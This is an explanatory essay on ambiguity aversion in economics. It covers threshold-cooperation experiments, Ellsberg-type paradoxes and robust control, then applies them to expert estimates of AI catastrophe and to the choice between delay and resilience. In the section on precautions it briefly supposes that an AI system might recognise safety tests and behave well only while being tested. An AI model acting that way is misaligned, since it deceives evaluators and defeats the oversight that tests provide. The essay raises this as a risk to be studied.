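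Later experiments have not found a clear effect either. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022), 318 students in groups of six took tokens from a shared resource. If a group took more than a threshold number of tokens, all its members got nothing. The threshold was either 100 for certain, or it could be 50, 100 or 150, with probabilities that the players knew in some cases but not in others.

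Without communication, players took an average of 16.5 tokens each when the threshold was certain, 19.5 when it was risky and 18.2 when it was ambiguous. Groups exceeded the threshold about 23%, 62% and 55% of the time, respectively. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues report no significant difference between risk and ambiguity. Players' ambiguity aversion, measured beforehand, generally did not predict how much they took. Letting group members exchange messages for 90 seconds before each decision helped under all three conditions.

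Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, studied 90 groups of four and found that groups who knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups who knew the range in which it lay. In a field experiment with 256 Colombian fishers, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, found that people who faced thresholds kept cooperating on average. Groups usually benefit from knowing the threshold's exact location, but knowing the probabilities of its possible locations seems to add little.

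### Free-riding without any ambiguity

Groups can fail to reach a threshold even when they know every probability. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran a game with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each member €0.05, and each member lost €15 if the group missed the threshold. The threshold was 150 chips on average, and every value in its range was equally likely.

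| Threshold | Best total for the group | Average total | Outcome for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 151 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 154 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the others had a chance of 30% to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 113 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

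The sudden change between the second and third rows follows from the €1 price of an expensive chip. If the range is 10 chips wide, each additional chip lowers the probability of the loss by 10 percentage points once the group is within that range. This saves the player who buys it €1.50 on average, more than the chip costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, the player saves only €0.75 and, even with the extra €0.05, does better by keeping the euro, although the same chip saves the group €7.50. Barrett and Dannenberg calculate that full cooperation stops being in each player's own interest once the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

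A single planner who cared about the whole group would always contribute enough to reach the top of the range, so a wider range would lead the planner to contribute more. But the real groups contributed less when the range was wider.

The same conflict exists in the risky version of the game that Dannenberg and colleagues ran. The group does best when contributions total €100, for example when four players give €16 and two give €18. A player who gives €16 can then expect to earn about €12.40. If that player gives nothing instead, the total of €84 still covers every threshold up to €80, and the player's expected earnings rise to about €17.80. The combined expected earnings of the other five fall by about €8.

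The players' explanations support this interpretation. In the ambiguous version, 40% said they had contributed less than planned because others contributed little, compared with 25% in the risky version and 3% in the certain one. Groups that started generously also tended to stay generous, while non-binding proposals did not reliably predict how much groups contributed when the threshold was ambiguous.

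When reaching a threshold takes most of a group's resources, the group may fail even if it knows exactly where the threshold is. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, studied 150 groups of five. When the threshold was known to be 150 tokens, three quarters of everything the players had, only 64% of groups reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, 28% of groups contributed 150. Other groups began with an average threshold of 100 and learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They then contributed more, but even with the most precise warning only 36% reached 150.

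### What one planner would do in the same games

A single planner who controlled all the money in these games would have no one to free-ride on, but ambiguity aversion could still lead that planner to contribute more or less.

In the token game, an ambiguity-neutral planner who considers the three thresholds equally likely takes 100 tokens, for an expected gain of about 67. Ambiguity aversion makes a maxmin planner who considers every probability distribution possible more careful. This planner takes only 50 tokens, because that amount is safe wherever the threshold lies.

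In Dannenberg and colleagues' game, an ambiguity-neutral planner who puts equal weight on the 13 thresholds contributes €100, while a maxmin planner contributes nothing. If nearly all the balls are on €240, the planner can reach the threshold only by spending everything, and any smaller contribution is wasted. Keeping all the money guarantees at least €24, or 10% of the group's €240. As in the insurance models, whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers contributions depends on whether prevention works under the pessimistic model.

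The small differences between risk and ambiguity in the two experiments happen to match these predictions, since players contributed less in one and took less in the other. But neither difference is statistically clear, and free-riding could have produced both.

### Changing plans and refusing information

Even if most people are ambiguity averse, a planner may have good reasons not to be. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion leads to irrational behaviour. It can make people abandon their own plans and refuse free information. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, illustrates both problems.

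Suppose a maxmin player can win $100. Someone will draw a ball and announce whether it is yellow. If it is, the player wins; otherwise, the player bets on red or black.

1. Before the draw, the player plans to bet on black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3 and "red or yellow" could have a chance as low as 1/3.
2. The ball turns out not to be yellow. It is therefore one of 30 red balls or an unknown number of black ones, between 0 and 60.
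3. The probability of red is now at least 1/3, while the probability of black could be zero. The player switches to red.
4. A player who foresees the switch would rather not hear the announcement, because it replaces a known 2/3 chance of winning with one that could be as low as 1/3. If utility is proportional to money, the player would pay up to about $33 to avoid it.

An expected-utility player never pays to avoid information, because they can simply ignore it. An ambiguity-averse planner, however, might cancel research on a threshold for fear that the results would make them change their plan. The player could also insist on betting on black after the announcement, but the only reason to do so would be the possibility of a yellow ball, which has been ruled out.

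### Acting without grounds for a single probability

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, David Schmeidler, Massimo Marinacci and others have defended ambiguity aversion as a rational response to missing information. Savage's axioms imply that a planner acts on a single probability for every event, but they provide no method for finding it. In Berger and Bosetti's summary, a rational person may be able to calculate with probabilities and still recognise that expected utility requires more information than is available.

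Savage told the philosopher Karl Popper in 1958 that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, but despaired of finding one (quoted in Hansen 2026, *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*). Climate policy has faced the same problem. A 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, quoted by Berger and Marinacci, warned that governments "cannot simply maximize net benefits mechanically" when they cannot measure the risks precisely.

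In 2010, Gilboa and colleagues proposed two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong.

The earlier example with models at 1% and 9% shows how the two standards differ. If a measure is worth adopting only when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points, supporters of both models should agree to adopt one that halves the hazard, because it exceeds that threshold under either model. A measure that removes the hazard only under the optimistic model is worth adopting under that model and useless under the other, so someone who trusts neither model completely could reasonably adopt it or refuse it.

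This defence gives a planner good reason not to invent a probability, but it does not determine what to do instead. The planner could still use maxmin, the smooth model or robust control, which can lead to different policies.

Poor calculation cannot fully explain why people avoid ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti tested this with the coin-toss urn, which offers the same 50% chance of winning as the known urn. Among those who recognised the two as equivalent, 22 of 41 policymakers and 93 of 134 students still avoided the unknown mix. Poor calculation may be part of the explanation, since 18 of the 24 policymakers who avoided the coin-toss urn also avoided the unknown mix. Other experiments have found a closer link between these two kinds of avoidance.

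None of this answers Al-Najjar and Weinstein, because people who calculate perfectly can still make plans they will later abandon.

### The price of consistent plans

Recursive models, such as Lemoine and Traeger's, remove the inconsistency by working backwards. The planner first decides what to do at each future date, then values today's options assuming those decisions will follow, and so never makes a plan that they will later reject.

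In the urn example, a recursive maxmin player first considers what to do after the announcement. Betting on red will be best then, with a worst-case chance of winning of 1/3. At the earlier stage, the worst case is that the ball has no chance of being yellow, so the whole plan is worth a 1/3 chance of winning. The player sticks to this plan after the announcement.

The plan to bet on black is now worth nothing. Its worst case combines an urn without yellow balls at the first stage and an urn without black balls at the second. No urn can meet both conditions, since 60 of the balls are black or yellow. By taking the worst case separately at each stage, the player also acts as if the probability of red could be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though they know it is 1/3.

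The same thing can happen with tipping points. Suppose two experts agree that the next two steps of warming together carry a 50% chance of tipping the system. One believes all the danger lies in the first step, and the other believes it all lies in the second. If the planner still considers both experts' views after a safe first step, the worst case is 50% at each step. The planner then acts on a total probability of 75%, which neither expert believes.

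Even a consistent player may not welcome information. A player who widens the range of probabilities only when expecting an announcement would still pay to avoid it. Always using the wider range removes any reason to avoid the announcement, but it means always ignoring part of what the player knows about the urn.

Hansen builds the sets of possible probabilities, and the penalties for departing from them, recursively to keep plans consistent. For a planner who must make decisions every year, this is probably better than announcing policies that nobody will carry out. But some of the extra caution in a recursive model may come from how it combines worst cases over time, rather than from the evidence or the planner's dislike of ambiguity.

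### How much distrust the data allow

A planner who accepts ambiguity aversion has to choose its strength, which in robust control means choosing the robustness parameter θ. Hansen, Sargent and others have suggested using detection-error probabilities to set θ. These measure how easily a planner could use data to distinguish the distorted model from the original.

The detection-error probability is the chance that a statistician who sees *T* years of data will be wrong in their best guess about which of the two models generated them, if both models were equally likely beforehand. At 50%, the data are useless for telling the models apart. Near zero, the statistician would almost certainly detect the distortion, so the planner has little reason to fear it. Economists often choose θ so that the probability is around 10% or 20%.

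This works well in the pollution model. If the adversary adds a constant hidden trend *v*, measured in standard deviations of the yearly shocks, the detection-error probability is

Φ(−v√T / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the earlier numerical example, a planner with θ = 10 feared a trend of 0.73 when the stock was 30. With 50 years of data, the statistician would mistake one model for the other only about 0.5% of the time. That planner worries about an error that the data would already have revealed. At θ = 20, the feared trend is about 0.36 and the detection-error probability is about 10%. Emissions are then 5% lower than under full trust, instead of 10% lower. Data on ordinary shocks can thus rule out a good deal of excessive caution.

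For a system that can tip only once, the data are much less informative. Suppose the planner's best guess is a hazard *h* of 0.1% a year, and the adversary multiplies it by *g*. In the cases below, the statistician's best strategy is to choose the distorted model if the system tips within 50 years and the original if it does not. The detection-error probability is

½ · [(1 − exp(−hT)) + exp(−ghT)]

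The last column in the table gives the price of hazard compared with full trust, for the same loss from tipping.

| Worst-case hazard per year | Chance of surviving 50 years | Detection-error probability | Price of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 48% | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 61% | 33% | 3.9 times |
| 3.8% | 15% | 10% | 10.2 times |

A planner who follows the 10% rule can therefore multiply the hazard by up to 38 and value each unit of prevention about ten times as highly as a planner who trusts the model, so the rule hardly limits the choice of θ.

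With records from 100 similar and independent lakes instead of one, the detection-error probability for a doubled hazard would fall from 48% to about 18%. Ecologists can sometimes collect such records for lakes or reefs, but not for the Atlantic circulation, because there is only one.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard stays the same. When the planet warms beyond its previous maximum, past data provide very little information about the hazard of further warming. Two models may make the same predictions for everything observed so far and differ only at higher temperatures. The detection-error probability is then 50%, however large that difference is, so the rule permits any amount of distrust.

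Hansen recommends varying the penalty and examining the worst-case probabilities it implies. He also recommends checking how much those probabilities change the value of different policies. He stresses that they do not represent the policymaker's beliefs. Someone must still judge whether a worst-case hazard of, say, 1% or 4% a year is plausible enough to guard against. For an unprecedented event, that judgement depends largely on the same experts whose disagreement created the ambiguity.

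## What the results imply for AI catastrophe probabilities

Researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill much or all of humanity. Their estimates differ widely, and because the event has no precedent, nobody can check them against past outcomes. A planner deciding how fast AI should develop therefore faces ambiguity as well as risk. The tipping-point and insurance models deal with pollution, fisheries, climate and personal losses, so applying them to AI requires inference. They can still help identify which facts about AI would make ambiguity aversion a reason to slow down and which would make it a reason to go ahead.

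### What calibration would take

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A weather forecaster can demonstrate this within a few years, because each day's forecast can be checked against whether it rained. A probability is uncalibrated if nobody has made that comparison for forecasts of its kind, though it may still be about right.

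Waiting to see whether an AI catastrophe happens would barely help us choose between low estimates of its probability. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 1%, and another puts it at one in a million. The first considers a safe century 99% likely, and the second considers it almost certain. A statistician who considered both forecasters equally credible, and used the outcome to guess which was right, would be wrong 49.5% of the time.

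The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that forecasters can earn trust about rare disasters by doing well on other questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second may overstate a rare danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a standard scoring rule needs about 100 million questions to rank them correctly with 95% confidence.

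That number falls to roughly 100,000 if both forecasters answer the same questions, and to about 1,000 if all the questions concern events with a probability below 1%. A tournament on rare events could therefore expose the exaggeration. But its questions would have to cover events that happen now and then, such as floods or bank failures, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant correlation between participants' estimates of long-term risk and their accuracy on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then.

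Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which weakens the case for trusting the experts, who were also more worried about AI.

### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel that it questions repeatedly. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked AI experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

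| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median answers, so half of the experts gave higher figures and half gave lower ones.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures for a much shorter period. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers over three rounds. If organisations and governments took no further measures, the average probability of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, and 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%.

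In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked them several versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

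### Why the numbers differ so much

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues included any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An event could meet that definition while killing far fewer than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050.

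Wording affects estimates even when the event is nearly the same. AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to different versions of the extinction question. Those asked only about disasters caused by a human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, twice that of those asked about any disaster caused by AI, even though the broader event includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely.

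The answer format had a far greater effect in an experiment from the tournament. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%.

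Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. That is consistent with a median of 5%, since people may worry more about harms they consider likelier.

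The choice between median and mean matters just as much to a planner. The AI Impacts question with a median of 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. A planner who weighted all respondents equally and was neutral towards ambiguity would act on the mean, which is more than three times the more widely quoted median.

For the same reason, a disagreement of several orders of magnitude can matter less than it seems. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to 5% and to a figure a million times lower. The average is 2.5%, and it would still be 2.5% if the lower figure were zero. The smooth planner from the earlier examples would consider this disagreement as bad as a known risk of 2.8%. The weight the planner gives to the 5% matters most.

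### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates too unreliable for public policy and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can derive a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but no similar set of cases exists for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the danger from large asteroids because they know the physics and have records of many small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement.

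In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

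Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. AI Impacts checked for a related bias and found that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This suggests that the result is not due to worried people being more likely to respond. The check cannot rule out bias from a belief in AI's power that most AI researchers share.

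There is also a political objection. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation that reasonable people can accept, and a forecaster's hunch is not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such forecasts. They favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

### The reply that every policy assumes a probability

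Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase the danger. In her reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, asks by how much. A claim like theirs already depends on an implicit model of what AI will do. AI Impacts similarly argues that a government that rushes a technology is betting on a guess about its harms, just as one that regulates it is.

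Suppose a safety rule would reduce welfare by 1 unit and remove a danger that threatens 500 units. A government that believes the rule would work, but rejects it because the welfare loss is too large, behaves like an expected-utility planner who puts the probability of the 500-unit loss below 0.2%. This is true even if the government refuses to state a probability.

That argument is weaker against someone who does not maximise expected utility. Such a person can decline to form a single probability and adopt only policies that look good under every reasonable model. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to this, but they stress only the case where the risk is low. A reader commenting on their essay asks whether policies should not also be helpful if the risk is high. If both cases count, unrestricted development also fails the test, because it does badly under the pessimists' model. The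 choice then has to rest on something other than the probabilities, which for Narayanan and Kapoor is the burden of proof on those who would limit freedom.

Hickman also hoped that short-term forecasts about AI would show whose models to trust. The tournament's first results give little support to that hope, but most of the questions are still unresolved, and many of the resolved ones were not about AI.

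### What economic models do with the probability

Experts' guesses about p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner build illustrative scenarios to match such guesses, without predicting which is right, and ask how much a planner would pay to reduce the probability to zero.

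A simple version of that question shows how much depends on the guess. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, set so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. To remove a probability *p* that everyone dies now, the planner would permanently give up a share of consumption equal to

1 − exp(−6p)

At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, this is 2.3% of consumption. At the AI experts' median of 3%, it is 16.5%. A neutral planner who trusts both groups equally would pay 9.6%, and the smooth planner would pay 10.1%. The choice of whom to believe therefore matters far more than ambiguity aversion does. (The calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would raise all of these figures.)

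A planner may be willing to pay a great deal to avoid a catastrophe even when the companies or countries developing AI are not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so its size doesn't affect when each competitor decides to deploy.

In a simplified version of the argument, a successful system is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other side. Any deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 2,000.

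- A side that deploys first expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000, or −110.
- A side that lets its rival deploy first expects −0.1 × 2,000, or −200.

Going first improves a side's payoff by 90, and would do so even if the loss from catastrophe were 20,000. Both sides would prefer that nobody deployed, since each would then get zero.

Ambiguity aversion does not stop this race. If the probability of catastrophe could be 1% or 19%, going first is better by 99 under the first model and by 81 under the second. A smooth or maxmin decision-maker prefers any option that is better under every model, so each side still goes first. A planner who could stop both sides would respond to the ambiguity.

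The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study whether to cooperate or defect before a race begins. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. For a race already under way, Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or sharing the winner's gains. In the simplified version, a side gains nothing by going first if it would get the same reward either way.

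### Many small steps or one large decision

Lemoine and Traeger's ambiguity multiplier is above one when the hazard is small and below one when it is large, so ambiguity aversion raises the value of lowering a small hazard and reduces the value of lowering a large one. Its effect on the value of reducing AI risk therefore depends on whether the danger comes a little at a time or all at once.

The experts' medians for rapid progress imply a hazard of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. At such levels, ambiguity aversion would make each reduction in the hazard more valuable. But if a planner thinks a single decision to deploy has a 75% chance of ending in disaster, aversion can make a small safety improvement to that decision less valuable. In the earlier square-root example, the averse planner values the improvement 17% less than a neutral planner does, although the averse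 planner would pay more to avoid the decision altogether.

The medians cannot show which description is right, because even if the danger lay in one decision at an unknown date, forecasters would still spread its probability over many years.

Dividing a decision into steps makes it safer if people can learn something along the way and stop, but not by itself. Fifty steps with a hazard of 1.4% each together carry the same 50% chance of disaster as one large step, and without discounting, Lemoine and Traeger's planner would value the two equally. If half of all routes to disaster gave a clear warning in time, and everyone heeded it, the 50% would fall to 25%.

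Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, but Tan argues that such warnings would not deter competitors, because the winner would still take everything. Developers could agree in advance on a series of limits to AI's abilities and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards, a rule that would not depend on any probability of catastrophe.

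### Does delay work if the pessimists are right?

As in the insurance models, ambiguity aversion favours precautions that help most under the worst model. Two invented cases show how this could affect a decision about whether to delay a powerful AI system by several years. In both, the average risk of catastrophe is 6% without the delay and 3% with it.

In the case that favours delay, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% under one model and 10% under the other. These figures are the experts' medians, used here for illustration. Safety research during the delay would halve the risk under either model.

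In the case that favours proceeding, the present risk is 6% in both models. In one model, researchers use a delay to make the system safe, but in the other the delay achieves nothing, perhaps because the safety problem is too hard or a rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

The last three columns show the largest cost, in percentage points of catastrophe probability, that each planner would accept for the delay.

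| Case | Risk without delay | Risk with delay | Neutral | Smooth | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research halves the risk in both models | 2% or 10% | 1% or 5% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Delay works in only one model | 6% | 0% or 6% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 |

If delaying means losing 3 points, the neutral planner is indifferent in both cases. The smooth planner delays in the first case and proceeds in the second, even though its attitude to ambiguity is the same in both.

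Real precautions could fall into either category. Keeping a system switched off protects people even if the system is more dangerous than its developers believe. Safety tests are less certain to help. The dangerous capabilities in Saeri and colleagues' survey include deception and situational awareness, and a system that recognises a test and behaves well during it may pass while still being dangerous. Testing would then protect people least if the pessimists are right. A pause by one country would also protect people less if its rivals are reckless.

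Saeri and colleagues also asked about a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations". Only five of the 24 risks then stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%, so the experts expect precautions to help, on average. Comparing each expert's answers for the two scenarios, much as Berger and colleagues did for the Atlantic circulation, would show whether ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for precautions. It does if the most worried experts also expect the largest reductions, but it may not if they think mitigation is futile.

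### The benefits that a delay gives up

The harm from a delay is also uncertain. Advanced AI might cure diseases or help prevent pandemics and wars, and if so, a delay would mean the deaths of people who could have been saved. Ambiguity about those benefits works like ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions, which led an ambiguity-averse planner to cut less.

In the case where research halves the risk in both models, the loss from delay could be either 0 or 6 points instead of a known 3. The neutral planner is indifferent in every row below.

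| Cost of the delay | Smooth planner's net gain from delaying, in points |
|---|---|
| Known to be 3 | +0.6 |
| 0 or 6, unrelated to how dangerous AI is | +0.1 |
| 6 if the risk is 2%, 0 if it is 10% | +0.7 |
| 0 if the risk is 2%, 6 if it is 10% | −0.4 |

When the cost is unrelated to the danger, ambiguity about the cost removes about three quarters of the extra value that the smooth planner saw in delay. When the two are related, the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on the direction of the relationship. Someone who expects AI to be extremely powerful may expect it to be both more dangerous and more useful. The last row then applies, and ambiguity aversion favours proceeding. If AI would do the most good in the world where it is easiest to control, the third row applies, and ambiguity aversion favours delay.

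Expert forecasts offer little support for one of these possible benefits, a reduction in other catastrophes. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of that, which leaves about 5 for other causes. If progress is slow, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, roughly 30% of the total, which implies another 4 to 5 points from other causes. Subtracting medians is crude, but these figures do not suggest that rapid progress would make other catastrophes of this size much rarer. The figures do not cover ordinary deaths from disease, where the benefit could be larger.

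### Resilience instead of slowing down

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for AI's harms than restrict its development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and call for policies that reduce uncertainty. They restate the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* and discuss measures that do not require governments to control what companies release. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute published both pieces.

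Some resilience measures, such as backup power and spare hospital capacity, are self-insurance because they limit the damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack. As in the pollution model, a planner who spends more on self-insurance has less reason to spend on prevention.

Distrust of the probabilities makes that effect stronger. Under the robust-control formula for a tipping hazard, a planner with a robustness parameter θ of 100 values each unit of hazard at 172 when the loss is 100. If resilience halves the loss, the value falls by 62%, to 65, compared with a 50% fall for a planner who trusts the probabilities. If resilience is cheap and effective, an ambiguity-averse planner could therefore reasonably slow AI less than they would without resilience.

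How well resilience works depends on the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents most often expected a major harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Stronger infrastructure and better defences would plausibly help against both. They would help much less against a system that could defeat every defence, which is what the most pessimistic experts have in mind. Against such a system, resilience has the same weakness as a delay that works in only one model, and ambiguity aversion could reduce spending on it too.

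### What remains after the catastrophe

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive and in need of whatever resources remain, whereas extinction leaves nobody to need them. In the insurance example, this difference changed an ambiguity-averse planner's willingness to pay for prevention by only one or two percent, raising it if the disaster was fatal and lowering it if the disaster left poor survivors. AI Impacts' main extinction question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so its results cannot show which outcome respondents had in mind.

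Total loss has a larger effect if people believe they cannot change the odds. A fixed hazard of extinction works like a higher discount rate, as it did for the fishery that might collapse completely. Someone who expects an even chance of extinction within 25 years faces a hazard of about 2.7% a year, which nearly doubles a discount rate of 3% and gives them less reason to save or to make investments that pay off slowly. Tan reports that Growiec and Prettner find this impatience also reduces investment in projects that would lower the risk. Ambiguity aversion could worsen this problem by raising the hazard that people act on.

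Some people count all the lives that future generations would have lived, which makes extinction enormously worse than any other disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person does. Distrust of the probabilities magnifies the effect of a larger loss. If the loss grows from 100 to 1,000, a planner who trusts the probabilities values each unit of hazard ten times as highly, while for the planner with θ = 100 the value rises from 172 to about 2.2 million. With θ = 1,000, the value at the larger loss would be about 1,700, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to help anyone choose between the two values of θ.
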